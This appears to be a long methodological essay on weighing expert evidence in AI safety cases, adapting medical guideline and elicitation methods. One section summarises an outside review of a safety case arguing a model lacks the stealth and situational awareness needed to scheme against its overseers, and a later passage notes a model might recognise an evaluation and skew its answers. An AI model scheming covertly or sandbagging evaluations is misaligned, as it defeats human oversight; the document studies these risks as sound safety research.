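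Her opinion may well rest on those 100 patients. But colleagues who hear only the opinion can't ask how long she followed them, or how many would have survived without an operation.

Schünemann and colleagues define evidence as facts, "actual or asserted", that someone intends to use in support of a conclusion. Because asserted facts are included, an expert's report counts as evidence before anyone has checked it, and it may turn out to be wrong. Expert evidence consists of what a knowledgeable or skilful person has observed or experienced, described with as little interpretation as possible. It differs from expert opinion roughly as a study's results differ from its authors' conclusions. Patients count as experts too, on matters such as what a treatment is like to live with.

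An opinion may rest on solid experience or on none. *Experts and evidence*, a *BMJ* blog post by Archi, gives an example of each. Archi thinks doctors should be on their guard with the chemotherapy drug melphalan, after seeing more than a dozen courses of it and more than half of the children vomiting despite anti-sickness medicine. Archi has never tried morris dancing but also thinks that no one should take it up.

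One of the first uses of the method was in a guideline on catastrophic antiphospholipid syndrome, a disease in which blood clots form rapidly in several organs. About half of the patients die, and the medical literature contained only about 500 cases. Schünemann and colleagues asked experts to record on a structured form how many patients they had seen and how large an effect they estimated each treatment had. They pooled the answers, appraised them as they would a case series, and presented them to the guideline panel with the rest of the evidence. They rated the certainty very low because of risk of bias and imprecision. They defended the approach by arguing that the panel had to recommend something, and that individual doctors were already treating patients based on far fewer cases and their own memories.

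The form mixed observations with estimates, though. A doctor can count the patients they have seen, but to judge the size of a treatment's effect, they have to imagine how the same patients would have done without it. A form for AI experts should record observations and estimates separately.

*Strategies for eliciting and synthesizing evidence for guidelines in rare diseases* (Pai, Yeung and colleagues, 2019) describes how panels used the forms. For a haemophilia guideline, experts had to leave out their opinions and report only what they could attest to from unpublished data or their own observations. Each expert had to sign off on the answers. On the antiphospholipid panel, the forms showed that only one expert had ever used the drug rituximab, so the others' views of it were not based on their own practice. Many members of that panel admitted that they saw the relevance and direction of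 the evidence differently after setting out their experience in rough numbers.

Pai and colleagues' panel may also have counted some patients twice. It had reviewed published reports before consulting an international registry of patients with the syndrome, but the registry's staff had recruited some of their cases from those reports. AI experts create the same problem when several read the same evaluation and each reports a view of it as a separate judgment.

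A later panel surveyed its members about blood clots in children, and their answers drew on about 12,000 cases in all (GRADE Working Group, *Expert Evidence*, 2021). The members did not have to consult patients' charts, although its designers suggested that doing so would make the survey more rigorous. If doctors tend to remember the patients who recovered, asking more doctors repeats the error, however many cases they have seen. *GRADE Notes 4* (El Mikati, Begin and colleagues, 2024) recommends looking for usable data in patient registries before collecting expert evidence. An AI developer would do well to search its own test logs before asking people what they recall.

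### When experts may add evidence

During discussions, experts on a panel sometimes mention results that nobody else has seen and nobody can check. Schünemann and colleagues want panels to agree beforehand on when members may introduce evidence. Normally, nobody should add evidence after members have received and commented on the summary documents and settled the final versions. A panel that wants to allow exceptions should agree on the conditions and the procedure.

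The World Health Organization needed such an exception when one of its panels was deciding whether nurses, midwives or doctors should perform cryotherapy, a freezing treatment for precancerous changes in the cervix. Evidence suggested that nurses got better results. But during the meeting, the panel learned that junior doctors earned less than nurses and midwives in some countries, so a strong recommendation for nurses could have left poorer places with less treatment and done more harm than good. Ideally, someone would have collected salary data in advance. Because nobody had, the members described what they knew about pay in their own countries, so that everyone had the same information and the report could record the reasons.

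Something similar is likely to happen in release meetings at AI companies. An engineer might say that she tried the model on a laboratory problem the night before and it was hopeless. Her colleagues should consider this but not treat it as decisive. She can write down what she tried and what happened so that the reviewers can read it before anyone votes.

The written record also has to connect each piece of evidence to the claim it supports. Schünemann and colleagues criticise a guideline on traditional Chinese medicine for skin disease because it doesn't do this. Its developers reviewed the research, gathered information from experts and held a vote, but the published version doesn't show which evidence the experts considered for each recommendation, so readers can't judge how far to trust any of the recommendations.

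Schünemann and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes time and money. They also say it might lead panels to give expert evidence too much weight, although they expect the opposite because appraisal tends to expose weaknesses. They want panels to use it only where research is unavailable or inadequate. They had tried the forms in just a few guidelines and called for proper evaluation. Pai and colleagues did not compare recommendations made with and without the forms. There is good reason to think that the forms make judgments easier to inspect, but little evidence yet that they make them more accurate.

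### Disagreements over the distinction

*The Semmelweis Framework* (Nagavci, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a proposed addition to GRADE, puts recommendations that rest on expert evidence in its lowest class, "expert judgement". Panels may word these recommendations only as "consider" or "consider avoiding", and give them no certainty rating, so that readers don't mistake them for evidence-based advice. The restriction on wording is sensible, but the same class includes case reports, reasoning from mechanisms and the panel's collective judgment, so it puts the surgeon's 100 patients back in the same category as her opinion of the operation.

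The meaning of "expert evidence" is also starting to change. Irvine, Spivack and colleagues, in the *Abstracts of the ERICA ERN research conference* (2026), plan to show panel members registry data on a rare birth defect and have them rate how well they think each treatment works, on a scale from harm to benefit. They call a summary of the ratings "expert evidence". Under Schünemann and colleagues' definition, the registry data are evidence and the ratings are opinion. The UK government's *Forensic science activities interpretation and communication* bars opinion from factual reports and requires scientists who expect to give an opinion in court to follow the rules for "expert evidence". A lawyer reading a safety case could easily take the phrase to mean the opposite of what a guideline panel means by it.

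In a letter to the *BMJ*, *What is opinion and what is evidence?*, Forsyth (2019), a retired consultant paediatrician, objected to separating opinion from evidence. Forsyth pointed out that medicine is not an exact science and that the best clinicians are thought to have reliable judgment as well as knowledge. In a reply on the *BMJ* website, Charles Eregie, a professor of child health, summarised Forsyth's proposal as counting both facts and opinions as evidence and ranking them in a hierarchy.

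This point has some merit, because the boundary is less sharp than the prostate example suggests. Even "none of them died of prostate cancer" depends on someone judging the cause of each death. Schünemann and colleagues allow for this by asking experts to minimise interpretation rather than eliminate it. JBI also cites an argument that decisions would still need expert opinion however well developed evidence-based medicine became.

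But ranking opinions as evidence would cause two problems. If the surgeon's 100 patients count as evidence and her opinion of the operation counts as more evidence, the same patients are counted twice. Giving all opinions one rank would also credit well-founded and baseless ones equally, which was the trouble with the old hierarchies. A safety case can keep Forsyth's experts and their opinions, as long as it records each opinion separately from the observations and states how the expert got from the observations to the opinion.

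### A reporting form for AI experts

An AI developer could use a form much like the medical ones, but with more detail about the conditions, because a model's performance depends on the version, the prompts and the tools. Erika Frey, a doctoral student, suggested in a *BMJ* reply to Schünemann and colleagues that evidence be defined as "facts in context", since the right amount of water to drink depends on the heat and the drinker's health. The number of tasks someone completed with a model is just as hard to interpret without its context.

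Three of the eight invented experts who put the uplift below 5 points gave no basis for their answers. Suppose one of them, a microbiologist who answered 2, now fills in a form. Its contents are also invented.

| Entry | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Question | How many percentage points does the model add to a novice's chance of completing the work? |
| System | The release version, with its safeguards switched off and no web search |
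| What I did | In 40 hours I attempted 12 harmless stand-in tasks outside my own field, following only the model's advice |
| What happened | I completed 3 of the 12 |
| Comparison | None; I did not attempt the tasks without the model |
| Records | Full logs of the conversations, and a laboratory notebook |
| Other sources | None |
| My estimate | 2 points, and probably between 0 and 8 |
| How I got there | I have training that a novice lacks, so a novice would complete fewer tasks |
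| What would change my mind | A novice completing any of the 9 tasks that I could not |
| Interests | The developer paid me for the 40 hours |
| Signed and dated | Yes |

A reviewer can check an expert's statement "In 40 hours I completed 3 of 12 tasks" against the logs. If she had instead written "The model is not dangerous", the reviewer couldn't check it this way. That statement combines an estimate, an inference and a value judgment, and covers kinds of harm she never tested.

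A reviewer who has the form can also see that her observation gives her estimate little support, and that the figure of 2 comes almost entirely from her reasoning about novices. The model's uplift for her was 25 points if she would have completed none of the tasks by herself, but zero if she would have completed the same three. Even as a measure of her success with the model, 3 out of 12 is very imprecise, with a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 57 per cent. That interval assumes the tasks were independent, which they probably were not.

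More hours from the same expert would not help much. Suppose novices succeed 20 per cent of the time without the model and 25 per cent with it, which is the 5-point difference the developer cares about. With the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, a study would need about 1,100 attempts in each group. No individual's experience could settle whether a difference this small exists. An expert can still help by noticing a task that the model makes easy.

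Suppose that on the other nine forms, the five experts who extrapolated from an earlier model all cite the same study. The expert who answered 10 cites it too, but assumes that the newer model has improved more. Two experts leave the observations blank. The expert who answered 25 writes that she watched two beginners complete a stand-in task with the model after each had failed without it. Hers is the only comparison of performance with and without the model, although the beginners may have learned something from their first attempt. The ten experts' reported evidence therefore consists of one study of an earlier model, one microbiologist's 40 hours, and observations of two beginners.

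This means the developer should not treat the panel as an eight-to-two vote, although it doesn't make 25 the right answer. The developer also knows what to do next, because a blank entry on a form is often a reason to gather new observations. This is easier for AI developers than for doctors, who can't produce more patients with a rare disease in time for a panel meeting. A developer can give an expert access to the model on Monday and have new observations by Friday.

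### An outside review of a published safety case

Few AI safety cases have had a thorough public audit by outsiders. One exception is the case Phuong and colleagues published for Google DeepMind in 2025, which Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months and had little contact with the company.

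The case is an inability argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Its premise is that the model would need two abilities to cause such harm. One is stealth, or acting without its overseers noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is at least basic situational awareness, meaning some grasp of what it is and where it is operating. Tests indicate that the model lacks at least one of these abilities.

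The argument holds if the premise is true. Even a good test result is relevant only because of that premise, which is an inference that no test in the case checks directly.

DeepMind labelled the support for the situational awareness part of the premise "expert consensus" and cited two sources, Cotra (2022) and Ngo and colleagues (2024). According to Barrett and colleagues, these sources support at most the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety. They do not establish that "basic" awareness is the right minimum for severe harm. DeepMind claimed consensus on this threshold even though it also cited a second group of sources to describe disagreement among experts about what level and type of awareness a model would need.

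Two sources would be weak evidence of a consensus even if they agreed with the premise. If DeepMind had labelled this part of the premise as an inference, a reader would have looked for the reasoning straight away.

Another part of the premise had a similar problem. DeepMind argued that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under comparable oversight would need exceptional stealth. This argument was labelled "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company. They called this an intuitive analogy.

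The reviewers offered two counter-examples to the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, which the reviewers estimate cost the United Kingdom alone at least 2 billion dollars. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars after faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Neither incident involved stealth. Knight Capital's losses fall short of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is a billion dollars. Both incidents were also accidents, so they are weak evidence of how easily someone could cause such harm on purpose without being caught beforehand. But the CrowdStrike incident is enough to refute the unqualified claim.

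Barrett and colleagues then assessed how strongly the test results supported each claim by asking how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. For stealth, they found moderate support for the claim that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment, where it would matter. For situational awareness, they also found moderate support for a claim about the behaviours in the tests and weak support for the claim about deployment.

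The gap between moderate and weak is the inference from the tests to the world. DeepMind's case included a claim that the proxy tasks reflect the stealth needed for real scheming, but placed evidence beneath it without an argument explaining why the one supports the other. An auditor would mark that missing argument as a judgment that someone had made and not written down. (The reviewers' ratings are judgments as well. Two members of the team made them, and they gave no numbers in their main text because the likelihoods would have been too subjective.)

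The case also lacked value judgments. It did not define "severe harm", and in another paper DeepMind had written that whether a harm is severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" but one for society. That view is reasonable, but without a definition the reviewers had to choose their own before they could begin. DeepMind also listed several defeaters it considered important and maintained that the case would still hold in the near future, but it did not say how large the remaining risks were or why they were acceptable.

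Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standard of a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it only as research. They praised its clear structure and the decision to release the tests. They could criticise the case because DeepMind had published its premises and labelled its evidence in more detail than most developers do. Some evidence will have to stay confidential, particularly observations about hazardous laboratory work, and for such evidence developers can't simply follow the medical practice of publishing experts' reports. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers state that this evidence exists, explain what it contributes to the argument, and let trusted outside reviewers see it where possible.

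### Deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold

Developers make their most consequential judgments when they decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, because that determines which safeguards the model needs. The decision is easy if the test results are far from the threshold, but when they are inconclusive, someone at the company has to use their judgment.

Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could keep its existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Applying this standard required an estimate of the distance, an inference that the tests measured it, and a value judgment about how much distance was enough. Anthropic made the determination itself. The policy also provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, a post in every version up to 2.2, according to GovAI's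 *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerns AI research and development. If the model had crossed it, the company would have had to write an affirmative case identifying the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. Anthropic added a caveat about confidently ruling out the threshold, but did not qualify the determination itself.

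Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which it called a comprehensive rewrite. The company now publishes Risk Reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.1, took effect on 2 April and covers external review of these reports, including how to select reviewers and what access they have. Any figure for the risk of something that has never happened is an estimate, so it now matters more where the company's figures come from.

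Google DeepMind tests for what it calls critical capability levels, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro it set an alert threshold for each to provide a margin. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes any model it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay below the critical level too. This gives it a clear rule for a question the tests can't settle, but the rule depends on an inference about how fast capabilities grow. Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness, and some of the skills behind stealth, also make a product more useful, so developers are working to increase them. Barrett and colleagues want the safety case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

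OpenAI's September 2026 guidance lets any of the senior leaders reviewing a training run veto it, which at least makes clear who has that power. But the guidance governs whether training continues, which is a different decision from whether a model has reached a threshold.

A developer could publish more than a yes or no without revealing anything hazardous. It could report how far the model was from the threshold, with a range, explain why it believes the tests measure the capability, and name the person who decided that the margin was large enough. Guideline panels that use GRADE already publish their certainty alongside their recommendations. A reviewer would learn much more from "below the threshold, with low certainty" than from "does not cross".

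## Choosing experts and eliciting their estimates

After recording what she has seen, an expert still has to turn it into an estimate, which will depend partly on how someone asks for it. Elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining estimates from several experts and combining them. Medical researchers use it when they can't recruit enough patients. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in children with a rare inflammation of the arteries that would have needed 513 patients by a conventional calculation. The investigators expected to recruit 40, so they elicited doctors' estimates to combine with the trial data.

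### Writing a question that experts can answer

The developer in the running example asked ten experts how many percentage points the model would add to a novice's chance of completing the work. Two experts who agree about everything the model can do could still give different answers if one pictures a chemistry graduate with a month to do the work and the other pictures a teenager with a weekend.

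SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risk, ran into this problem in a pilot study. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating malware with a language model's help. The experts wanted to know how well defended the victims were, how skilled the criminals were at using language models, and how long they had. The question also left unclear whether the model could solve a given test task once or every time. Of the seven experts who answered all the questions, two had misread what they were estimating, so the researchers discarded their answers.

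An AI developer can start from the elements of a GRADE question, but it also needs to add a date and the conditions of access, because the model, its tools and its safeguards can all change. The developer might write its question as follows (the details are invented).

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults with a science degree and no laboratory training |
| System | The release version as of 1 March, with safeguards and web search switched on |
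| Comparison | Web search without the model |
| Outcome | Completing one named, harmless stand-in task in a supervised laboratory within ten days |

Each expert then estimates how many out of 100 such people would complete the task with web search alone, and how many would complete it with the model.

Jiang and colleagues recommend this form because doctors find it easier to think about a number of patients than about an odds ratio. They warn that an expert will anchor one answer on the other, so the two are not independent. They also suggest that if doctors have no experience of a treatment, researchers should ask them only how patients do without it. On the invented panel, the two experts who reported no observations would estimate the success rate with web search and leave the other estimates to the rest of the panel.

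The new question is about a harmless task, so someone could later run the study and check the answers, but the developer also has to ask how far the uplift carries over to hazardous work. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's fuller account of its approach, discusses how finely to divide a question. Narrow questions are easier to answer and show where the risk comes from. However, experts may each imagine a different route to the harm, and their combined answers may then not describe a coherent scenario.

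The question no longer includes the word "meaningful". Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that "meaningful uplift", a common phrase in AI policy, is too loose for anyone to enforce consistently. The developer uses a threshold of 5 points instead, but the panel only estimates the uplift. It would be sensible to withhold the threshold from the panel until the estimates are in, because an expert who knows it may start judging whether the company should release the model.

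Jiang and colleagues also want two independent specialists to check the wording, and they give experts a practice question on something unrelated, such as the temperature at noon tomorrow.

### Delphi and IDEA

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. All the experts receive the same briefing, and each privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and arguments, and the experts revise their estimates. This process repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle. The experts don't have to travel or be free at the same time, so a panel can be large. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 experts.

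Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group by reputation, but people who learn they are outliers still tend to move towards the middle. A panel can therefore reach a false consensus without anyone having learned more about the question, and a reader who sees only the final round can't distinguish this from agreement based on evidence.

The IDEA protocol is a modified form of Delphi in which the experts don't have to agree. Its name gives the four stages.

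1. Investigate: each expert studies the evidence and answers alone.
2. Discuss: the facilitator shows everyone the anonymous answers, and the experts talk about why they differ.
3. Estimate: each expert answers again in private.
4. Aggregate: an analyst combines the second set of answers by calculation.

For each quantity, the facilitator asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and the best estimate, in that order. The facilitator then asks how confident the expert is, from 50 to 100 per cent, that the true value lies between the lowest and highest values. Asking for the extremes first makes the expert consider how she might be wrong in either direction before she gives a best estimate. Letting her choose the confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence, since people asked for a 90 per cent interval usually make it too narrow.

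Experts will choose different confidence levels, so the analyst has to convert their intervals to a standard level. A simple convention is to stretch or shrink each side of the interval in proportion to the confidence level. If an expert gives a lowest value *L*, a best estimate *B*, a highest value *U* and a confidence *C*, the interval at the standard level *S* runs from *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C* to *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*.

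The invented microbiologist gave a best estimate of 2 points and a range from 0 to 8. If she is 60 per cent confident in that range, her 80 per cent interval runs from about −0.7 to 10 points. A negative uplift is possible because a model can mislead a novice. The developer had counted her among the eight experts who put the uplift below 5, but her interval extends to twice that.

The discussion stage is supposed to clear up misunderstandings and bring out evidence. Experts using IDEA also "consider the opposite" by looking for reasons why an event may or may not happen (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021, *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*). In *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues*, a study of security and human enhancement with 33 participants, the organisers kept scores anonymous in both rounds and did not seek consensus, so that group pressure would not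 distort individual judgments. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a case study in natural resource management, notes that discussion may also reveal that experts have different causal models in mind. A developer would want to know this even if the experts' estimates matched.

IDEA does not correct an error that all the experts share. If they have all read the same misleading study, a second round will leave them just as wrong and perhaps more confident. The intervals can also be hard to interpret. Hanea and colleagues point out that upper and lower bounds on the probability of a single event have no clear operational meaning, and that many researchers ask for them mainly to help experts think through their best estimate. Asking about 100 novices avoids this difficulty.

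### Rating and ranking methods in guidelines

Medical guideline panels often need to decide what doctors should do rather than estimate a number. The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, developed in the 1980s, lets them do this without forcing agreement. A panel, usually of nine clinicians, receives a review of the evidence and a long list of specific scenarios, such as a given operation for a patient of a certain age with certain symptoms. Each member privately rates every scenario from 1 (very inappropriate) to 9 (very appropriate). The members then meet, see how the anonymous ratings were distributed, discuss them and rate again.

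The treatment counts as appropriate in that scenario if the panel's median rating is 7 to 9, and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. It counts as uncertain if the median falls in between or the panel is split. A nine-member panel is split when at least three members rate the treatment 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9. This rule prevents a chair from presenting a divided panel as a moderate one, and the detailed scenarios reduce misunderstandings over wording. But a rating of 7 combines how likely a benefit is with how much it matters, so it can't be used as an estimate. AI developers could use the method to ask which safeguards suit which uses, but not to estimate the uplift.

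The nominal group technique is better suited to collecting ideas. Members write down their ideas in silence, then take turns reading one out until the list is complete. The group clarifies the ideas, and each member ranks them privately. Starting in silence stops the first confident speaker from setting the agenda. A safety case team could use the technique to list possible defeaters before making any estimates. It produces a ranking rather than probabilities, and it misses any danger that no member has thought of.

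### Who sits on the panel

A panel on the invented leaf claim needs people who understand laboratory work, people who can reason about probability and people who know the model. Few people can do all three. Jackson and colleagues report a workshop in which 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed where estimates should come from. The participants thought meaningful estimates required experts with both deep subject knowledge and a good understanding of AI, and that such experts were very rare. Jackson and colleagues reply that practical knowledge of how AI systems work is likely to spread.

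Some participants suggested using professional forecasters, since the best generalists can match specialists on certain questions. Others doubted they could do so on highly technical questions, such as how much a particular capability helps with one step of a cyberattack. SaferAI later found a useful compromise, in which experienced forecasters ran the discussions and probed the specialists' reasoning, while the specialists supplied the numerical estimates.

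Jiang and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 experts and warn against relying on reputation. They cite research by Burgman and colleagues in which neither publication record nor years of experience predicted accuracy well. They also worry that people eager to take part may have stronger views than those who decline. Choosing at random from a list of qualified people would help, but the list has to be long enough. If it isn't, the organisers can ask people why they declined and see whether the reasons might be related to their views.

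People who know the model can tell the panel what a test measured and which tools the testers switched on. But most of these people work for the developer or have been paid by it.

### Conflicts of interest

Under the standards for clinical guidelines that the US Institute of Medicine published in 2011, candidates for a panel disclose their interests before they are appointed. Members with conflicts should be a minority, the chair should have none, and funders should have no role in developing the guideline. In 2015 the Guidelines International Network added that nobody with a direct financial conflict should decide the direction or strength of a recommendation, although experts with conflicts may contribute to the discussion. Both organisations also recognise conflicts that don't involve money, such as a researcher's attachment to her own published findings.

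An employee of an AI developer, particularly one with shares, has a direct financial interest in the model's release. Under rules like these, employees could brief the panel and correct factual mistakes, but could not chair it or contribute to the pooled estimate.

Contractors are a harder case. The invented microbiologist's fee for her 40 hours does not depend on her answer, but if she hopes for another contract, she has a reason not to alarm the client. The developer could fix all fees in advance and let an outside body choose and pay the experts. The developer could also publish the pooled estimate with and without its contractors' answers. If the two differed a lot, a reviewer would know to examine the contractors' reasoning.

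Conflicts of interest can also push estimates upwards. A rival developer's employee might gain from a delayed release, and a campaigner who has warned about such models for years would find it awkward to estimate zero uplift. The person who designed the benchmark has an interest in others considering it relevant.

The rule about funders is the hardest to transfer. A medical society can assess a drug without the manufacturer's permission, because the trials are published and pharmacies stock the drug. Before release, only the developer can give a panel access to its model, and it usually also pays for the safety case. It can come closest to the medical rule by having someone else choose the experts, word the questions and run the rounds. Jiang and colleagues likewise prefer experts who are not involved in the trial. In SaferAI's pilot, one workshop participant also co-wrote the paper, which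 matters little in a trial of a method but would be a fair objection to a safety case.

### SaferAI's estimates of cyber risk

The pilot, published in March 2025, was a two-hour online workshop. SaferAI invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted and seven finished. Two of the seven were excluded for misreading the question. The researchers chose five exercises from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises that records how long the fastest human team took on each. The times for the five ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each exercise, the experts assumed that it was the hardest a model could solve and estimated the chance that criminals using the model would create working malware. The researchers told them that the chance without a model was 25 per cent.

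Murray and colleagues concluded that models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the chance to between 30 and 35 per cent, and that a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to between 40 and 65 per cent. The experts had 15 minutes per exercise. Some said afterwards that doing the exercises in order of difficulty had nudged their estimates upwards.

SaferAI divided the experts into two groups to keep the discussion manageable, and the groups settled on different arguments. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard exercises would help them greatly. Group B thought the exercises were isolated puzzles, quite unlike the messy work of making real malware.

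On the fourth exercise, the three estimates in Group A ranged from 40 to 60 per cent before discussion and from 55 to 60 per cent after it. The two in Group B went from 32 and 35 per cent to 33 per cent each. If SaferAI had convened only Group A, it could have reported near-agreement on about 58 per cent. If it had convened only Group B, it could have reported full agreement on 33 per cent. The mean of all five final estimates is 48 per cent, which is not close to any estimate the experts gave. These groups are tiny, but they show how easily a false consensus can arise. Splitting a panel in two takes little effort and helps check for one.

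By December 2025, SaferAI had a fuller method with six steps. The researchers choose scenarios and break each one down into the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success at each stage and the damage they do. They estimate these quantities for a world without AI and pick benchmarks to indicate what a model can do. Experts then estimate how each quantity would change as benchmark performance rises. Finally, a computer draws random values from the experts' ranges many thousands of times to produce a distribution for the total risk.

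Murray and colleagues also fixed several problems with the pilot. They now define "can solve" to mean that a model succeeds at a task more than 90% of the time, and the experts work in their own time after some practice in forecasting. To test whether an expert reviewer was paying attention, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and the planted errors may have been easier to spot than natural ones.

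The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. Each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

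An expert whose estimate is far from the rest of the panel's has some reason to be less sure, so Murray and colleagues checked whether outliers gave wider ranges. Some did and others hardly adjusted at all. The correlations between distance from the panel and width of range went from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. This measures consistency with the group, and the whole group could be wrong. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure a third of its size, and another gave the same answer for every level of model capability.

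The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. A safety case could still use such a study to show which attack step the experts disagree about most, and therefore which experiment to run next.

### Language models as panellists

Because human panels are expensive, some researchers have tried replacing them with language models. SaferAI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional identities and had it estimate the probabilities and other quantities in SaferAI's scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, where the researchers could compare the model with a human panel, its probabilities were within 6 per cent of the panel's on average, but its estimates of other quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps compounded, so the panel's estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

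Lorenz and Fritz (2026) automated the whole Delphi procedure in *Scalable Delphi*. Five instances of a language model play experts such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each gives an estimate with reasons, another instance summarises the answers without attribution, and the five then revise their estimates. A conventional study with three rounds takes three to four months, whereas the automated version can be rerun whenever the evidence changes.

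Nobody can check an estimate of criminals' success directly, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on predicting benchmark scores. They showed the panels how various AI agents had scored on three hacking benchmarks and asked for a score they had withheld. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken, were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the panels did far worse. The panellists' ranges contained the true score only 39 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the benchmark.

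Predicting a missing score from a table of similar scores is much easier than predicting what criminals will do, so this test gives the method only limited support. Lorenz and Fritz also reran SaferAI's pilot. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. GPT-5.1 could plausibly pass for a member of Group A, but this agreement doesn't show that Group A's estimates are correct.

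Simulated panels are cheap to rerun, which makes them useful for testing questions. In a repeat of the ransomware study, the panels' estimates of ransom payments were oddly low. The briefing gave the share of victims who pay (30 per cent) and the amount they pay (550,000 dollars), and most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two. Once the researchers stated that the question was about victims who pay, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6 per cent of the human median. A developer could find this kind of ambiguity in an afternoon, before consulting any human experts.

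These panels are also prone to false consensus. After seeing one another's arguments, simulated experts running on the same model differed by 0.5 points, down from 2.4. When the same simulated expert was run on different models, the difference fell only from 4.8 points to 4.4. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to a panel. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round estimates and by the disagreement between models.

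Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues reported on in September 2026 worried that the approach was new and lacked validation. Others were keen to try it because human experts are scarce and expensive. Jackson and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, add three further doubts.

There are three main objections to using AI models as experts. The first is circularity, since the estimates come from the same kind of system being assessed, and a more capable model might recognise an evaluation and skew its answers. Proponents reply that this calls for validation and human oversight rather than a ban. The second is that a model's estimates reflect its training data, which favour well-documented subjects. Proponents argue that a structured procedure helps, though it can't supply knowledge missing from the data. The third is legitimacy, because policymakers may distrust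 an automated estimate even if it is accurate. Proponents suggest combining models with human experts and being open about the method.

They also warn that relying too heavily on elicitation moves the uncertainty into subjective judgment, which applies to human panels as well. Researchers turn to elicitation partly because existing tests don't measure what matters, so they propose improving the tests at the same time. For now, a developer could reasonably use language models to try out its questions and look for missing arguments, as long as it doesn't count the models as extra experts. It should not use the model under review for any of this.

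### Pooling the ten estimates

After the experts give their estimates, they can negotiate a joint figure, as in the Sheffield method (SHELF), or an analyst can calculate one by combining the estimates. Most analysts give every expert equal weight, because weighting by past performance requires a record of how accurate each expert has been.

The ten invented answers were 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 10 and 25 percentage points. The simplest ways to pool them are the mean and the median. Forecasters often prefer the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, an analyst converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the *n* odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back into a probability.

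An uplift is a difference between two probabilities, so this method needs a baseline, which the developer never asked about. Treating the uplifts as probabilities would not work, because a single answer of 0 would make the pooled result 0 whatever the other nine were. The ten answers imply that 20 to 45 per cent of novices would succeed with the model if 20 per cent succeed without it, and 1 to 26 per cent if 1 per cent succeed without it. The table gives the pooled uplift in percentage points for each method.

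| Method | All ten answers | Without the answer of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Median | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Geometric mean of odds, baseline 20 per cent | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Geometric mean of odds, baseline 1 per cent | 2.5 | 1.7 |

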